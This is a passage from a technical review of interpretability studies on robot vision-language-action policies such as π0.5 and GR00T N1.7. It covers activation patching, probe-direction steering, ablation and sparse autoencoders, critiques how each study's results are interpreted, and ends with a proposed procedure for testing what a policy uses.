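Jiang and colleagues also examined how much the instruction contributes to the action expert. For each action position $i$, they added up the vectors that attention brings from input position $j$ over all layers and heads. The length of this sum $e_{ij}$, relative to the others, gives a share:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\|e_{ij}\|}{\sum_{j'}\|e_{ij'}\|}$$

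In π0.5, the instruction tokens' combined share was 25.6–27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulation benchmark with two-armed robots) and 9.7% on a real robot. In GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5–23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%, respectively. Jiang's team calls these contributions weak.

Whether a quarter of the contribution is weak depends on the comparison. If an instruction has 12 tokens and two camera images have 512 patches in total, the words occupy 2.3% of the positions, and a quarter is more than ten times that share. Measuring contributions by vector length also ignores cancellation. Suppose two image patches contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and a word contributes (0, 0.5). The word's share is 20%, although the patches cancel and the word provides the entire net effect. An image position may also carry information that it received from the instruction in an earlier layer, which this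 measure would count as the image's contribution.

In one π0.5 example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up. The attention matches the robot's behaviour, but one example cannot show that it caused the error.

Jiang's team also looked at how fine-tuning reorganises the instruction's hidden states in π0.5. They split the states into 12 components that the original and fine-tuned models share. For each component, they measured how much of its variance only the scene could explain and how much only the named object could. In every layer they analysed from the second onwards, all 12 components shifted towards the scene and away from the object.

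A probe can still read the object perfectly after such a shift. Suppose one entry of the state is ±10 depending on the scene, and another is ±1 depending on the object. The object accounts for about 1% of the variance, but the sign of the second entry always identifies it. Later layers might respond mostly to the large entry or be very sensitive to the small one. Measuring the variance cannot distinguish these possibilities, so a researcher has to change the state and observe the result.

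### Copying hidden states between runs

Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching to study π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, copying the attention output of each action-expert layer between runs with different instructions. To vary the instructions, they substituted synonyms or more general words, reversed directions, named absent objects, or used an empty string.

For GR00T N1.7, the effects were strongest in early layers and faded after the middle of the module. Reversing directions such as "left" and "right" had some of the largest effects, especially around layers 3, 5 and 7. These estimates come mainly from derivatives, which closely matched real patching for this policy but not for π0.5.

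They also used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment to compare the arrangement of the hidden states under the original and changed instructions. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction barely altered this arrangement, although it greatly changed the predicted velocity. Replacing the instruction with an empty string altered the arrangement most. The size of a change in the hidden states is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the movement.

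The study measured error relative to the original demonstration and did not run the robot. Changing "left" to "right" in the instruction therefore increases the error both for a policy that follows the new instruction and for one whose predictions merely get worse. The results show where language affects the prediction, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

Grant and colleagues ran the policies in more than 420,000 simulated episodes across all their experiments. In one experiment, they recorded the states of π0.5's action expert during task A. They then gave the policy task B in another scene and, at every moment, replaced the states after the last two expert layers with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the policy's commands resembled those of task A more than those of task B. When they used random vectors of the same size instead, the results were near chance.

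They conclude that the policy stores "coordinate-bound motor programs", which send the arm to fixed places in the workspace. But this result follows almost automatically from the intervention. The final projection computes the velocity from the last layer's states alone. Once recorded states replace all of them, the current image and instruction can no longer affect the velocity. The paper's appendix gives the consequence:

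$$a_{\text{final}} = a_A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

Here $a_A$ is the recorded action from task A, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the starting noises of the two runs. If the two noises are equal, the policy reproduces the recorded action exactly. The experiment is then close to playing back the robot's recorded commands, which would send it to the old coordinates whether or not the policy normally uses coordinates to choose its actions.

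The same objection applies to their test on a real UR10e arm. After they moved the object by 10–15 cm, the arm went to the old location in all 50 trials with the recorded states. Without them, it went to the new location, so the unmodified policy can adjust to a moved object, at least over this distance.

Comparisons between policies are also difficult because the interventions differed in size. In SmolVLA, the recorded behaviour prevailed in only 52.1% of episodes, which the paper attributes to the interaction between the model's backbone and expert. But for technical reasons, the intervention on SmolVLA replaced only the output of the feed-forward network and left the rest of the residual stream in place, so one would expect a weaker effect.

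### Restoring a missing instruction

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is more informative because it changes an early layer of the backbone and lets the rest of the policy compute the movement. They replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length. Across the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, π0.5 then completed the intended task in 12 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the true instruction.

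Next, they kept the meaningless words but set the hidden states at those positions to their average values under the true instruction. Success returned to 137 of 150. Adding a single direction to the states, the same at every position, gave 113 successes. A random direction of the same size gave 6, and the edit for a different task gave 2. These controls are strong evidence that π0.5 uses this information to choose among goals.

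The edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of the backbone, but a pilot found no effect at layers 9 and 13. By those later layers, the information may have moved to other positions or to the action expert, which attends to every backbone layer. A probe may well still read the instruction there, as probes did in experiments by Jiang's team. High probe accuracy at a layer does not mean that an edit at that layer will change the behaviour.

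The experiment also gives direct evidence on pooling. In X-VLA, a flow-matching policy with about 1 billion parameters, a separate edit for each position restored the task in 50 of 90 episodes, while an edit averaged over positions restored it in only 14. In GR00T N1.5, the predecessor of N1.7, averaging reduced the number from 93 to 24 of 100. In π0.5, however, the averaged edit kept most of the effect. The harm from pooling depends on the policy, so researchers should check for it before they rely on pooled states.

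The edit did not work on OpenVLA-OFT, where it restored 8 of 30 episodes, compared with 6 without it. It also supplied a goal only where the instruction was missing. It is still unknown whether the same edit could make π0.5 pick up the milk when the scene favours the ketchup.

### Steering along a probe direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the hidden state, and steering shifts the state along it. Buurmeijer and colleagues compute the smallest shift that brings the probe's reading into a chosen range. If the reading $\hat\xi$ is below the lower limit $\xi_{\min}$, the shift is

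$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

where $w$ contains the probe's weights. Suppose $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the probe predicts that the robot will lift an object by 0.05 metres, while the researcher wants at least 0.20. The shift is then $0.15 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.09, 0.12)$, which raises the reading by exactly 0.15. The method adds this shift at every position and makes no change if the reading is already in range.

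The formula guarantees only the new reading. The robot may do something else, as in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues in which the direction that best read a mug's height moved the mug slightly the wrong way. Buurmeijer's team therefore tested the method in complete runs with π0.5. The table compares it with changing the prompt and with the value-vector steering of Häon and colleagues:

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified policy | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Probe direction |
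|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana for a blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl for an oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The first row is based on 100 real-robot runs per method and the others on 50 each. In the last two tasks, success meant picking up the chosen object, not completing the blender or oven task. Steering added only about 1% to the computing time.

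These large effects show that the directions can control the choice, but they don't establish what the directions represent. The "banana" direction might encode the object's identity, its colour or its place on the table. Swapping the positions of the banana and the fork would help separate these explanations. The study's main comparisons did not include a random shift of the same size, which would show how easily any disturbance changes the choice. Steering also shows only that a direction can affect the movement, not that the policy normally relies on it.

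### Removing a direction

Ablation tests whether a policy relies on a direction by removing it from the hidden state:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The probe then gives the same reading for every input. If the behaviour persists, the policy did not need that direction in the situations tested.

Grant and colleagues trained probes that explained 97–98% of the variance in π0.5's action coordinates. When they removed the directions the probes had found, the policy failed its tasks. This is evidence that the policy uses those directions, but removing the same number of random directions would be a useful comparison, because π0.5's action expert is sensitive to many kinds of damage.

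A null result is also hard to interpret. In another test, Grant's team found 20 of the 1,024 entries in the expert's last layer that separated four tasks with 71.9% accuracy. They copied these entries from one task into another. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed the second task every time. The policy may read the goal elsewhere, or the intervention may have been too small, since copying 15 entries associated with the movement itself had equally little effect.

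Models often store the same information in several directions, so removing one of them may change nothing. Before concluding that a policy ignores some information, a researcher should remove every direction from which a new probe can still recover it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Grant's team used this form:

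$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_e^\top z + b$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest values and sets the others to zero. There were four or eight times as many available directions as entries in the hidden state. A researcher checks when each direction is active, names it if possible, and then strengthens or removes it.

Before such an edit, it helps to check that the policy still works when the reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the original state. On OpenVLA, which chooses among 256 bins for each coordinate, the reconstructions captured 87–96% of the variance, but success fell to zero when Grant and colleagues inserted them at any layer except the last. With OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, success was 99.2%, and it averaged 80.1% in their broader test over all layers and four suites.

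The researchers attribute the failure on OpenVLA to small errors that select the wrong bin and accumulate over the seven tokens of a command. But an error of one bin would change a coordinate by only 0.4% of its range, so this explanation works only if the reconstructions cause jumps to distant bins. The researchers could check this by measuring the size of the errors. Discrete outputs may well be more fragile, but OpenVLA-OFT also differs from OpenVLA in its training and in predicting a whole chunk of actions at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of output type.

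Pooling caused an even clearer failure in π0.5's action expert. Reconstructing each of its 50 action positions separately gave an average success rate of 81.3%. Replacing all of them with one reconstruction of their average gave 3.3%, although the autoencoder explained over 95% of the variance in its training data. At the last layer, pooling fails because the final projection gives all 50 commands the same velocity when all 50 positions hold the same state.

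Sparse autoencoders can also be used for steering. In the experiment with the missing instruction, Grant's team built a direction from the 32 most relevant features at layer 5 of π0.5's backbone. It retained most of the effect of the full direction at that layer, restoring the chosen task in 64 of 150 episodes compared with 74. They also cite a 2026 study by Aiden Swann and others in which such features steered π0.5's choice of object on a real robot with an empty prompt. Neither experiment tested steering against a competing instruction.

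### A procedure for reading a policy

A useful test starts with a scene in which at least two actions are possible and only the instruction determines which is right. The researcher first records what the unmodified policy does under each instruction. The reading and the intervention then depend on the part of the policy:

| Part of the policy | Reading to take | Intervention to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
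| Layers of a policy that outputs action tokens | Logit lens over the action tokens | Copy states from a run with the other instruction and check whether the final tokens change as the reading predicts |
| Final states of a policy with a regression head | The head itself for the movement, and a probe for physical quantities | Shift the state along a direction that takes the head's derivative into account, and measure the quantity after the robot moves |
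| Backbone of a flow-matching policy | Linear probe at separate positions, for example for the location of the named object | Replace the states at the instruction positions in an early layer and record which object the robot picks up |
| Action expert of a flow-matching policy | The policy's own readout for the velocity, and a probe for anything else | Copy states at a middle layer, with the same noisy chunk in both runs, and compare the final velocities |

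For a probe, the researcher should hold out whole episodes and scenes, run a control task, and train the same probe on the input embeddings. If the embeddings do as well as the hidden states, the score is not evidence that the policy computed what the probe found. For an intervention, the researcher should compare the result with those of a random change of the same size and an edit taken from a different task. Finally, the researcher should let the robot act and record which object it goes to, because a success rate alone cannot distinguish a policy that follows the new instruction from one that the intervention has disrupted.
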